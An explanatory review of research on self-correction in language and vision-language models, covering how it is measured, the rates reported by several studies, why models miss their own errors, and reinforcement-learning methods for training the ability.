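# Self-correction in language and vision-language models: why it is rare and how training can make it learnable

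## What is self-correction, and how is it measured?

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, picking each from probabilities it computes from the text so far. It corrects itself when it gives a wrong answer, reviews it without being told it is wrong, and ends with the right one. This ability would be useful because in ordinary use nobody has the correct answer to check against. But the models that researchers have measured seldom correct themselves, and training that rewards only the final answer has seldom taught this ability.

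*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of self-correction. A model was asked what remainder (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) leaves when divided by 7, if n leaves remainder 2. It correctly reduced the product to 4 · 6 · 8 = 192, but then wrote that 192 leaves remainder 1, when it leaves 3. A second prompt asked the model to look again, without revealing that the first answer was wrong. This time the model replaced the 8 with its remainder, 1, before multiplying, got 24, and answered 3.

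### Where the feedback comes from

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines intrinsic self-correction as a model revising its answer using only its own capabilities. Outside feedback can come from a program that runs the model's code and returns a failed test, from a search engine, from another model, or from a user who objects. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses "self-correction" for revision with or without outside feedback. This broad usage is common, but it blurs the difference between noticing an error and repairing it. A model working alone has to find out that something is wrong, whereas a failed test supplies that information. Improvement after a failed test therefore shows that the model can repair an error, but not whether it could have noticed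 the error on its own.

Outside help is sometimes hard to spot. Huang and colleagues found that some earlier experiments had used the answer key to end the loop as soon as the answer was right, so the model never had a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. Without the key, self-correction lowered accuracy instead of raising it.

A weak first prompt can be similarly misleading. If the request for a review contains instructions that the original question lacked, the second answer may be better only because of those instructions. Huang and colleagues reran one such comparison, on a task of writing text under constraints. With the original prompts, the score rose from 53.0 to 61.1 after review. With a more informative first prompt, it started at 81.8 and fell to 75.1 after review. Kamoi and colleagues therefore ask that any test of self-correction start from the best first answer the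 model can produce with the information available. They also exclude majority voting over several independent answers, because it doesn't revise any of them.

### Two turns, or one response

Most experiments use two turns. The model answers, a second prompt asks for a review, and the model answers again. Kumar and colleagues use a second prompt saying that there "might be an error in the solution above". The model gets this prompt whether its answer was right or wrong, so the prompt carries no information about the particular answer. It is still not quite neutral, because wording affects how often a model changes its answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, found that a prompt urging criticism makes a model change more of its answers, including correct ones, while a prompt urging confidence makes it change fewer. Some protocols add a step in which the model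 writes a critique before answering again. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, use two steps for logic puzzles and word games and three for harder reasoning questions.

*Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (Ding, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines single-pass correction as one continuous response with a complete first answer, a special marker that signals reconsideration, and a complete second answer. The model needs no second prompt, which avoids the overhead of repeated prompting over a growing history. A researcher can also force another round by appending the marker manually.

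Reasoning models, which write out long working before they commit to an answer, already produce something that looks like self-correction. They reach a result, write "wait", and carry on, but the word alone doesn't show that they corrected anything. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) had a second language model mark every place in a response where the text arrives at a candidate answer, then checked each candidate against the key. Human judges accepted 94% of 426 candidates from a sample of 100 responses. The paper calls the text between two successive candidates a reflection. A reflection is confirmatory if the answer stays the same, right or wrong, and corrective if a wrong answer changes to a right one. It can also change a right answer to a wrong one, or one wrong answer to another. More than nine in ten reflections were confirmatory. Ding and colleagues found something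 similar when they appended "Wait" to a reasoning model's responses. Almost no answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

We can therefore measure self-correction by comparing the answers and ignoring the reflective vocabulary. The percentages Kang and colleagues report are shares of reflections, not problems, and a response with five candidate answers contributes four reflections. These measures also don't count a slip that the model catches partway through a calculation, before it has stated a first answer to compare with.

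### Four outcomes and one identity

When a model answers a problem twice, each answer can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 problems right at first. On its second attempt, it corrects 6 of its wrong answers and changes 4 of its right answers to wrong ones.

| | Second answer right | Second answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 56 (stays right) | 4 (correct-to-wrong) | 60 |
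| First answer wrong | 6 (wrong-to-correct) | 34 (stays wrong) | 40 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The 56 answers that stay right count towards both accuracies, so they drop out of the difference:

second accuracy − first accuracy = wrong-to-correct share − correct-to-wrong share

In this example, the identity gives 62% − 60% = 6% − 4%. It holds for any model and any data, so readers can use it to check published tables. For the untrained model of Kumar and colleagues, the first-attempt accuracy of 52.6%, plus 4.6% repaired, minus 15.8% spoiled, gives 41.4%, which matches the second accuracy they report.

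The net change in accuracy does not show how many answers a model repaired and how many it spoiled. A model that repaired 2 answers and spoiled none would also finish at 62. In one test by Stav and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired its answers to 12.75% of the problems and spoiled its answers to 13.25%. Accuracy fell by only half a percentage point, although about a quarter of the answers switched between right and wrong.

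A large wrong-to-correct share also doesn't prove much on its own, because accuracy rises only if more answers change from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 problems correctly and, when asked to review, answers each one again without looking at its first attempt. On average, 24 wrong answers become right and 24 right answers become wrong, so accuracy stays at 60%.

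There is a further trap in the denominators. The 6 repairs in the table are 6% of all problems, but they are 15% of the 40 wrong answers. Papers report both figures, often under similar names. Kumar and colleagues, Ding and colleagues, and Stav and colleagues all count shares of all problems. Yang and colleagues use conditional measures instead: the Critique Score (CS) is the chance that a wrong first answer becomes right, and the Confidence Level (CL) is the chance that a right one stays right. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) adopts the same pair. The two conventions translate into each other through the first accuracy:

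$$\text{Acc}_2 = \text{Acc}_1 \cdot CL + (1 - \text{Acc}_1) \cdot CS$$

In the example, CL is 56/60, or 93.3%, and CS is 6/40, or 15%, which again gives 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. The correction rate can look much higher as a share of wrong first answers than as a share of all problems. Yang and colleagues give Llama3-8B-Instruct a Critique Score of 44.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The model therefore fixes nearly half its mistakes, but since 71.0% of its first answers were right, these corrections cover only about 13% of all problems. For Qwen-Max, whose first answers were right 96.1% of the time, a score of 11.5% amounts to less than 0.5% of all problems.

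The share of all problems shows how much accuracy is at stake and how many examples of successful correction a training run would encounter. The conditional rate comes closer to measuring skill, but for a strong model it is based on very few cases. The formula also shows why reviewing gets riskier as models improve. A model that is right 95% of the time has 19 correct answers for every wrong one, so a review raises accuracy only if the model fixes wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it changes correct answers to wrong ones.

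### What a vision-language model adds

A vision-language model takes one or more images and a text question and answers in text. It usually has three parts. A vision encoder turns each image into numerical features. A connecting module converts these features into visual tokens, which have the same numerical format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the visual and text tokens together and generates the answer. In Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, the connecting module is a small two-layer network that compresses each 2 × 2 block of features into one visual token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Ding and colleagues train the 8-billion-parameter version.

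Vision-language models also output text, so the four outcomes and the identity apply to them unchanged. However, their errors can also start with the image. For example, a model may misread a number in a chart and then reason correctly from the wrong value.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Most attempts to teach self-correction build on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which needs problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several responses, called rollouts, to the same problem, and these form a group. The program then compares each final answer with the answer key. *VL-Rethinker* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to questions about images, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and no separate reward for the reasoning.

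The next step turns rewards into advantages, which express how much better or worse a rollout did than the others in its group. The standard recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. For rollout i in a group of G, with reward r_i:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

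If 2 out of 8 rollouts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right rollouts more probable and those in the wrong rollouts less probable. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes a large weight. If a share p of the rollouts in a group is right, each right rollout has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). That is 2.65 for one success in 8, and 7.9 for one in 64, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias that can be useful, because without the division, problems that the model almost always fails would count for less, and the few successes there may be worth learning from. If every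 rollout in the group earns the same reward, as when none succeeds, all advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group, a problem that Wang and colleagues call vanishing advantages.

Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so trainers usually split a large batch across several smaller updates. After the first update, the remaining rollouts come from a slightly older version of the model. GRPO compensates by weighting each token by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the older one, and it clips this ratio so that no single update moves the model too far. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSPO, which replaces the separate token ratios with their geometric mean, a single ratio for the whole response, on the grounds that the reward also applies to the whole response.

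Training text is called on-policy if the current model produced it, and off-policy otherwise. Rollouts left over from a slightly earlier version of the model are only mildly off-policy. Solutions by a stronger model are much more off-policy, and so is a response that a researcher has spliced together from two others, even if the model wrote both halves. The distinction matters especially for self-correction because a model must learn to repair its own mistakes, which change as it trains.

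Many training runs also include a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty lowers the training objective as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the one that training started from. Shao and colleagues add the penalty to the loss with a coefficient of 0.04, and Kumar and colleagues measure it against a fixed reference. The penalty discourages the model from drifting into odd text that happens to earn reward. If the coefficient is too high, the penalty also preserves the model's old behavior, including its tendency to leave a first answer unchanged.

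## How often do models correct their own mistakes?

### Asking a model to review its answer

In 2023, Huang and colleagues had four models answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again, with no hint about whether the first answer was right. All four models lost accuracy on both of the larger test sets. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% on GSM8K after one review and to 89.0% after two. Llama-2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, fell from 62.0% to 43.5% and then to 36.5%. GPT-3.5's accuracy barely changed on GSM8K (75.9% to 75.1%), but it fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Every model except GPT-3.5 was tested on only 200 questions per set, so GPT-4's first drop amounts to eight questions.

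After two reviews, GPT-3.5 still gave its original answer to 74.7% of the GSM8K problems. On the rest, it changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Rewording the review request made little difference. With three different wordings, GPT-4-Turbo scored between 88.0% and 91.0% on GSM8K after one review, compared with 91.5% without review. Each review takes two more calls to the model, and majority voting was a better use of the extra computation. When Huang and colleagues took a majority vote over three independent answers instead, the score of an earlier version of GPT-3.5 rose from 76.7% to 82.5%.

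Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, disputed the conclusion that models lack this ability. They attributed the negative results to the wording of the prompts and to the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. A request to "find problems with your answer" implies that the answer has problems. In their example, GPT-3.5 is asked where you would find a snake in tall grass and correctly answers "field", but it switches to "tropical forest" after such a request. It keeps "field" when the prompt asks it to verify the response without implying that it is wrong.

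Their argument about temperature treats the review as a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the model gives probability α to the verdict that its answer is correct. At temperature T, it reaches that verdict with probability

$$\frac{\alpha^{1/T}}{\alpha^{1/T} + (1-\alpha)^{1/T}}$$

With α = 0.7, the model rejects its answer 30% of the time at T = 1 and about 16% of the time at T = 0.5, and the rate approaches zero as T does. Randomness therefore makes a model reject some answers that it is more likely to keep.

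This can't be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at temperature zero, with a prompt saying that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect", and both models still lost accuracy. The gains under the improved conditions were also tiny. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step before its first answer, a review raised its accuracy on CommonSenseQA from 75.92% to 76.00% if it gave its verdict before its reasons, and to 76.49% if it gave its reasons first. If the test had the same 1,221 questions that Huang and colleagues used, which is consistent with the percentages, those gains are one question and seven questions. Without step-by-step reasoning in the first answer, the review either lowered the score by seven questions or raised it by seven. The increase brought accuracy to 75.92%, the same as step-by-step reasoning had achieved without a review.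 Liu and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that a neutral prompt avoids much of the damage, but much weaker evidence that the models could find their own errors.

### Some tasks are easier to check

A June 2026 analysis by Stav and colleagues found better results, at least for some tasks. They tested five newer models at temperature zero, and reviewing raised accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and test in the table below. The first number in each cell is the share of all problems where the model corrected a wrong answer, and the second is the share where it changed a right answer to a wrong one.

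| Model | SAT | BBEH, open-ended | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 32.5 / 2.1 | 12.7 / 4.1 | 8.5 / 9.75 | 9.0 / 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 / 0.0 | 9.9 / 6.8 | 12.75 / 13.25 | 11.0 / 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 / 0.4 | 14.1 / 2.4 | 7.0 / 3.25 | 15.0 / 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 / 0.4 | 14.8 / 9.6 | 15.5 / 9.75 | 15.5 / 8.5 |
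| Gemini Pro | 3.0 / 0.0 | 1.8 / 0.4 | 4.0 / 2.93 | 10.56 / 9.32 |

Solving a SAT problem means finding true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula. This can be very hard, but checking a proposed solution only requires substituting the values and seeing whether each clause is true. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) consists of expert-level questions. "Gemini Pro" refers to Gemini 3 Pro Preview on SAT and BBEH and to Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE.

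A useful baseline for these numbers is a model that ignores its first answer and tries the problem again. On average, it corrects as many answers as it spoils. If it solves a problem with probability p, it has a p(1 − p) chance of going from a wrong answer to a right one, and the same chance of going from right to wrong. The expected share of corrections across a test is the average of p(1 − p) over its problems. This share is largest when the model solves each problem half the time, and it is zero when the model always solves some problems and never solves the rest.

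On SAT, the models' corrections cannot be explained by fresh attempts at the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a repair rate of 17.9% and changed no correct answers to wrong ones, so it must have been changing its wrong answers selectively. On HLE, the same model's review looks much more like a fresh attempt. It first answered 11.0% of the questions correctly, but after review only 2.5% were still correct from that group. If it had an 11% chance on every question, two independent attempts would give about 9.8% repairs and 9.8% losses, compared with the observed 11.0% and 8.5%.

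Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate each BBEH task. Review helped more on tasks that the raters considered easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65) and on tasks that they thought needed more reasoning (0.54). When there is no clear standard to check against, a model reviewing its answer can replace it without good reason. In the word-association game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue on about 99% of turns, and its average score dropped from 0.990 to 0.889.

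The baseline is a single first answer, which uses less computation than an answer plus a review, so a longer first attempt might also have produced some of the SAT gain.

### Reviewing inside a long response

Reasoning models go back over their work without a second prompt, so researchers can also look for corrections in their ordinary responses. Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 rollouts from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. They found that over 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, and that for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

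Averaged over the five sets, each model's final answers were between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first answers it wrote. Qwen3-8B gained the most, from 81.2% to 84.7%. Results varied more on individual sets. Magistral-Small gained 8.6 points on a set of olympiad problems, while a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 lost 1.2 points on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for school students.

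The models generated a lot of text to get this improvement. Kang and colleagues report that 16.8% to 47.8% of tokens came after the first answer, depending on the model (the average token counts in their appendix give 15% to 41%). The models also rechecked their answers more on easier problems, where there was less to fix. Magistral-Small stated an answer 9.3 times per response on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems that current models find fairly easy, but only 3.9 times on the 2024 AIME.

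Comparing first and final answers doesn't by itself prove that the later text caused the gain, but Kang and colleagues also ran a test that comes close. They trained a small detector to recognise when Qwen3-8B had written an answer, and stopped its reasoning there. Accuracy fell by 3.8 points and the model used 29.9% fewer tokens. The loss is close to the 3.5 points that the first comparison credited to reflection, so the extra text does appear to improve accuracy, though only by a little per token.

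### Changing course before reaching an answer

A model might also correct itself before it states an answer, for example by abandoning one method halfway through and solving the problem with another. Comparing stated answers would miss this. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for such changes of method in more than a million responses. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 at 8 billion. Every 50 training steps, they sampled eight responses per problem at each of four temperatures. The two larger models worked only on MATH-500, while the smallest also attempted cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a jam.

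To detect changes of approach, a program first searched each response for phrases such as "wait", "scratch that" or "I was wrong". GPT-4o then read the responses that contained one and decided whether the model had actually revised its approach, answering "no" when in doubt. On 20 responses that volunteers also labelled, GPT-4o agreed with the majority 90% of the time. The volunteers agreed with each other only about 70% of the time, so even people find the category somewhat unclear. The category is also narrower than self-correction, because the volunteers were told to count only a change of method and ignore small fixes to arithmetic or algebra.

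These shifts appeared in 6.31% of responses. Most came from Rush Hour, where the smallest model shifted in 14.3% of its responses and solved almost nothing. In maths, the rates were 2.65% for the smallest model, 1.50% for Qwen2.5-7B and 5.04% for Llama. The rates didn't rise with training, even though accuracy did. Llama, for example, improved from 40.2% to 48.4% on MATH-500 over 500 steps.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tried DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o on MATH-500. The main text and the appendix disagree about the results: for DeepSeek-R1, the shift rate is at most 0.25% in one and about 5% in the other. Either figure is low, but neither says much about how DeepSeek-R1 normally works. It got only a little over half the problems right in this test, whereas a later version of the model got 98.4% right in the test by Kang and colleagues, so something in the set-up was probably holding it back.

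### Do harder problems explain the lower accuracy?

Responses with a shift were much less accurate. For the smallest model, pooled over all three tasks, 2.57% of them were correct, against 16.44% of the rest. This comparison is misleading because about five sixths of the shifts happened in Rush Hour, where nearly every response fails anyway. The maths results are more informative, with 14.4% accuracy with a shift and 32.7% without, a gap of 18.35 points. In crosswords, responses with a shift were more accurate, at 20.1% against 9.6%, but shifts were so rare there that the difference may be chance.

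Part of the gap in maths could still come from difficulty, because a model may change course mostly on problems it finds hard, which it gets wrong more often whether or not it shifts. To test this, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro fitted a regression that gives every problem its own baseline, so it effectively compares responses to the same problem with and without a shift. The gap shrank from 18.35 points to 8.31 for the smallest model, from 37.85 to 8.33 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 17.56 to 5.29 for Llama. Difficulty therefore accounts for between half and four fifths of the difference.

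The remaining five to eight points don't show that changing course does harm, although d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro describe the shifts as harmful. One response to a problem can go smoothly while another runs into a contradiction before any shift takes place. The second response is the one that will contain "wait" and a new method, and it might well have failed without the change too. The limit of 750 tokens per maths response may also matter, because a model that starts over halfway has fewer tokens left to finish. The data do rule out these shifts as a major source of right answers, because they are too rare and the responses that contain them fail too often.

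### Adding "Wait"

To make a model reconsider its answers, Ding and colleagues appended the word "Wait" to finished responses from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a vision-language reasoning model, and had it continue. The model corrected 0.3% of the answers and changed 0.2% from right to wrong, so accuracy rose from 79.8% to 79.9%. With "Alternatively" instead, it corrected none and changed 0.3% from right to wrong, and accuracy fell to 79.5%. The paper doesn't name the test set for this measurement, but the model also scored 79.8% on MathVista, which has 1,000 questions about maths in images. If that was the set, "Wait" led to three corrections and two new errors.

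Answering again from scratch would very likely have changed far more answers. If the model had a 79.8% chance of getting each question right, independent second attempts would correct 0.798 × 0.202, or 16.1%, of all answers and turn the same share from right to wrong. That is an upper limit, since real questions differ in difficulty. If the model instead always solved 70% of the questions, never solved 10.4%, and had an even chance on the other 19.6%, its first accuracy would still be 79.8%, and a second attempt would correct 4.9%. For a second attempt to correct only 0.3%, the even-chance questions would have to make up just 1.2% of the set, and the model would have to always succeed or always fail on each of the others.

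That seems implausible for a model that samples its answers with some randomness. More likely, the model isn't really making a second attempt. Its first line of reasoning is still in the text it continues from, and it arrives at the same answer again. This protects the right answers, but it also leaves hardly any corrections, good or bad, for a training method to work with.

### Why a forced second attempt helped in one study

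d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found something that looks like the opposite. They queried their models a second time with an added line, "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500, the smallest model's accuracy rose by 8.41 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. Out of 320,000 pairs of responses, 50,574 went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. The paper calls this an extrinsic trigger, but every response got the same line, so the correction is still intrinsic.

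Starting accuracy explains much of the difference. The last two columns below, calculated from the paper's counts, show the share of wrong first answers that the model corrected and the share of right first answers that it changed to wrong ones.

| Model | First accuracy | Second accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23.3% | 22.8% |
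| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | 33.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | 21.8% | 37.1% |

The smallest model was almost exactly as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one as to correct a wrong one. Its accuracy rose because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. A model that starts at 79.8% accuracy, like the one Ding and colleagues tested, would lose more than 13 percentage points at the same rates.

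The gain still shows that the second responses were better than the first, since independent second attempts of the same quality would have left accuracy unchanged. Qwen2.5-7B also did well from a higher starting point, correcting wrong answers at twice the rate at which it spoiled right ones, but Llama lost 4.19 points under the same treatment. Both models ran on only part of the data because of the computation required, so their figures are less certain.

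The form of the second attempt probably matters too. The added line prompts a complete new response with its own token limit, whereas "Wait" at the end of a finished response only extends an argument that already has a conclusion. A model that ran out of tokens or got the answer format wrong the first time gets another chance, and succeeding would count as a repair even if the model never found a mistake in its reasoning.

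Reconsidering also helped more when the model was unsure. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured the smallest model's uncertainty by how evenly it spread its probabilities over possible next tokens. Reconsidering raised accuracy from 19.7% to 35.1% on the most uncertain fifth of its maths responses, and from 35.9% to 41.8% on the rest. This suggests that asking for a second attempt only when the model is unsure could save compute. However, the uncertain responses started from a much lower accuracy, so they had more errors to repair.

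### Which models the figures describe

Much of this evidence comes from small models. The three that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro trained have 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the "Wait" measurement comes from one 8-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues used open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, along with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-Turbo, whose sizes OpenAI has not published. Kang and colleagues tested the widest known range, from 7 to 685 billion. The largest of their eight models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, had the highest first-answer accuracy, at 89.1%, and everything it wrote afterwards raised its accuracy by only about 1.5 points.

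Stav and colleagues tested the newest models covered here, and Anthropic and Google do not disclose the sizes of theirs. None of the studies includes the leading models of late 2026, whose correction rates could differ. Among the models in the June 2026 analysis, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the best first answers on SAT and BBEH but made the fewest repairs, on between 1.8% and 4.0% of all problems.

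## Why do models miss errors in their own answers?

To correct an answer, a model has to notice that the answer is wrong, find the mistake and fix it. A failure at any of these steps leaves the answer wrong, so a low correction rate doesn't show which step failed. Researchers test the steps separately by giving the model the result of one step and checking whether it can do the next.

### Noticing, locating and repairing

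The claim that finding the error is the bottleneck in self-correction goes back to *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023). They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that PaLM 2, a Google model, had written for five tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically and keeping track of shuffled objects. For four of the tasks, people without special expertise marked the first wrong step and agreed almost perfectly with one another. Language models did much worse. GPT-4, the best of the five tested, correctly located the first mistake or reported that there was none in 52.87% of the solutions. PaLM 2 reached at most 24.65% on its own solutions.

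Tyen and colleagues then gave PaLM 2 the true location of the error. Their program cut the solution off just before the wrong step, sampled that step again up to eight times until it came out differently, and let the model finish. This repaired between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Restarting from a random step repaired between 5% and 22%.

Knowing the location of an error clearly helps, but "can correct them" overstates the result, because more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every task even when the model was given the exact location. The method also makes repair easier than usual, because the model never has to deal with its mistake. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* that continuing from a correct beginning takes only the skills the model needed to answer in the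 first place.

Newer models seem to be better at finding errors. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) tests reasoning models on the same collection and concludes that they are starting to find errors that conventional models miss. However, the solutions in the collection come from PaLM 2, so the test measures how well these models find another model's mistakes, not their own.

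Samanta and colleagues tested eight open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, on their own solutions, which each model wrote in numbered steps. When its final answer was wrong, the model was told so and was asked to name the first faulty step, then restart from there. The researchers located the first error by the consensus of three Claude models, an imperfect standard. Depending on the model, 36% to 90% of restarts began before the first error. This fell to 17% to 67% when the same solution appeared as continuous text and the model had to quote the faulty passage. Restarts from an error-free beginning produced a right answer 2.7 times as often as restarts that kept the error. Part of that gap may reflect how hard the problems were, since a model probably finds its errors more easily on problems it can nearly solve.

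Without the answer key, the models also had to judge whether their answers were wrong. They flagged 75.7% of wrong answers, but also about a quarter of right ones. They corrected 10.8% of the answers that were wrong at first and made 3.9% of the right ones wrong. At these rates, reviewing answers raises accuracy only if fewer than about 73% of the first answers are right.

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tested three older models on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. GPT-3.5 flagged 81.5% of its wrong answers and Claude 3 Haiku only 10.1%, but they repaired similar shares, 26.8% and 29.1%, when asked to check and correct their work. Li concludes that how well a model detects its errors doesn't predict how well it corrects them. But the detection test used only wrong answers, so it didn't measure false alarms, and a model that calls nearly every solution incorrect would score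 well. A model can also repair an answer by solving the problem again, without finding the mistake.

Li also gave each model its own guess about where the error was. Repairs fell to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and to 12.8% for Claude 3 Haiku, so a bad guess about the location seems to have been worse for these two models than no guess. According to the abstract, these hints hurt all three models, but in the results table DeepSeek's repairs rose from five to eight out of 30.

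A small experiment in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, 2026) shows how shallow such a diagnosis can be. Qwen3-8B had to choose one of five causes each time it failed a question about a set of paragraphs. It chose formatting in 96 of 100 first diagnoses, and 58 of the 100 samples got stuck repeating that error. Some of these diagnoses may have been right, because Zhou reports that strict text matching caused some of the failures.

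### The same error in two places

A model that misses an error in its own answer may lack the knowledge to recognise it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these possibilities by placing the same error in two positions. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1, and the model continues from its own partial answer, which already contains "The answer is 3". In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model writes a reply. A model that fixes the error only in the second version has the knowledge to fix it but does not use it in the first.

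Tsui calls the relative difference the blind spot:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's own answer}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

A value of 0 means the position makes no difference, and a value of 1 means the model never recovers from the error in its own answer.

The benchmark has three datasets. SCLI5 contains trivial questions with obviously wrong answers. For GSM8K-SC, GPT-4.1 inserted reasoning errors into solutions to GSM8K problems. PRM800K-SC uses errors that other language models made on harder maths problems. Tsui tested 14 open models without reasoning training, at temperature zero with a 1,024-token limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared their final answers with the key. The table shows average accuracy, including in a third condition where "Wait" follows the error in the model's own answer.

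| Dataset | Problems | Error in own answer | Own answer, then "Wait" | Error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 286 | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| PRM800K-SC | 448 | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%. "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%, and "But" and "However" reduced it by less. Two closed models had smaller blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

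These results rule out missing knowledge as the main reason models miss the inserted errors. They don't quite establish that models treat their own statements more leniently, because the two versions differ in whose turn it is. A model can end its turn after writing "The answer is 3", but it has to reply to a user's message. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of role and position in the conversation. Stopping after "Wait" would also be awkward, so part of the blind spot may be a habit of stopping once an answer looks complete.

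Tsui looked for the cause inside two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Tsui compared their activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, at the last token of the error when it was in the model's own answer and when it was in the user's message. The average difference gives a direction that encodes the conversational role. Tsui then shifted the activations along this direction while the model processed an error in its own answer, as if the error had come from the user. On GSM8K-SC, the strongest shift raised Llama's accuracy from 1.9% to 31.4%, compared with 2.8% for a random shift of the same size. Accuracy was 65.2% when the error was in the user's message, so the shift closes a little under half the gap. This is good evidence that the signal for the role (or for the turn) affects correction. "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so it must work mostly in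 some other way.

Tsui also tested this on errors that models had made on their own. Wrong answers that three small models had given and left uncorrected were put in the user's message. The models then corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the source of the errors. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. A model's natural errors are concentrated in problems that it finds hard, whereas an inserted error can occur in a problem that it would otherwise solve.

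This also helps reconcile the benchmark with the test by Ding and colleagues, in which "Wait" corrected only 0.3% of a reasoning model's answers. Those were natural errors, and the model had already had a chance to review them. In the benchmark, reasoning models have little or no blind spot even without "Wait", so adding it can't help them much.

### What the training data leaves out

Tsui attributes the blind spot to fine-tuning data that rarely includes self-correction. People who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones, and synthetic data reflects that preference. To check this, Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in the training examples. In five widely used fine-tuning datasets, the median example contained none. In two datasets of text from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

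In a more informative test, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, and the blind spot shrank by 76.0% on average. On GSM8K-SC, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in the model's own answer, but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was in the user's message. That fall makes the remaining blind spot look smaller, at a reported 35% instead of the 44% it would be if measured against the original 65.2%. The improvement is still large, and over 98% of the traces came from outside maths, so the model probably learned a general habit rather than new mathematics.

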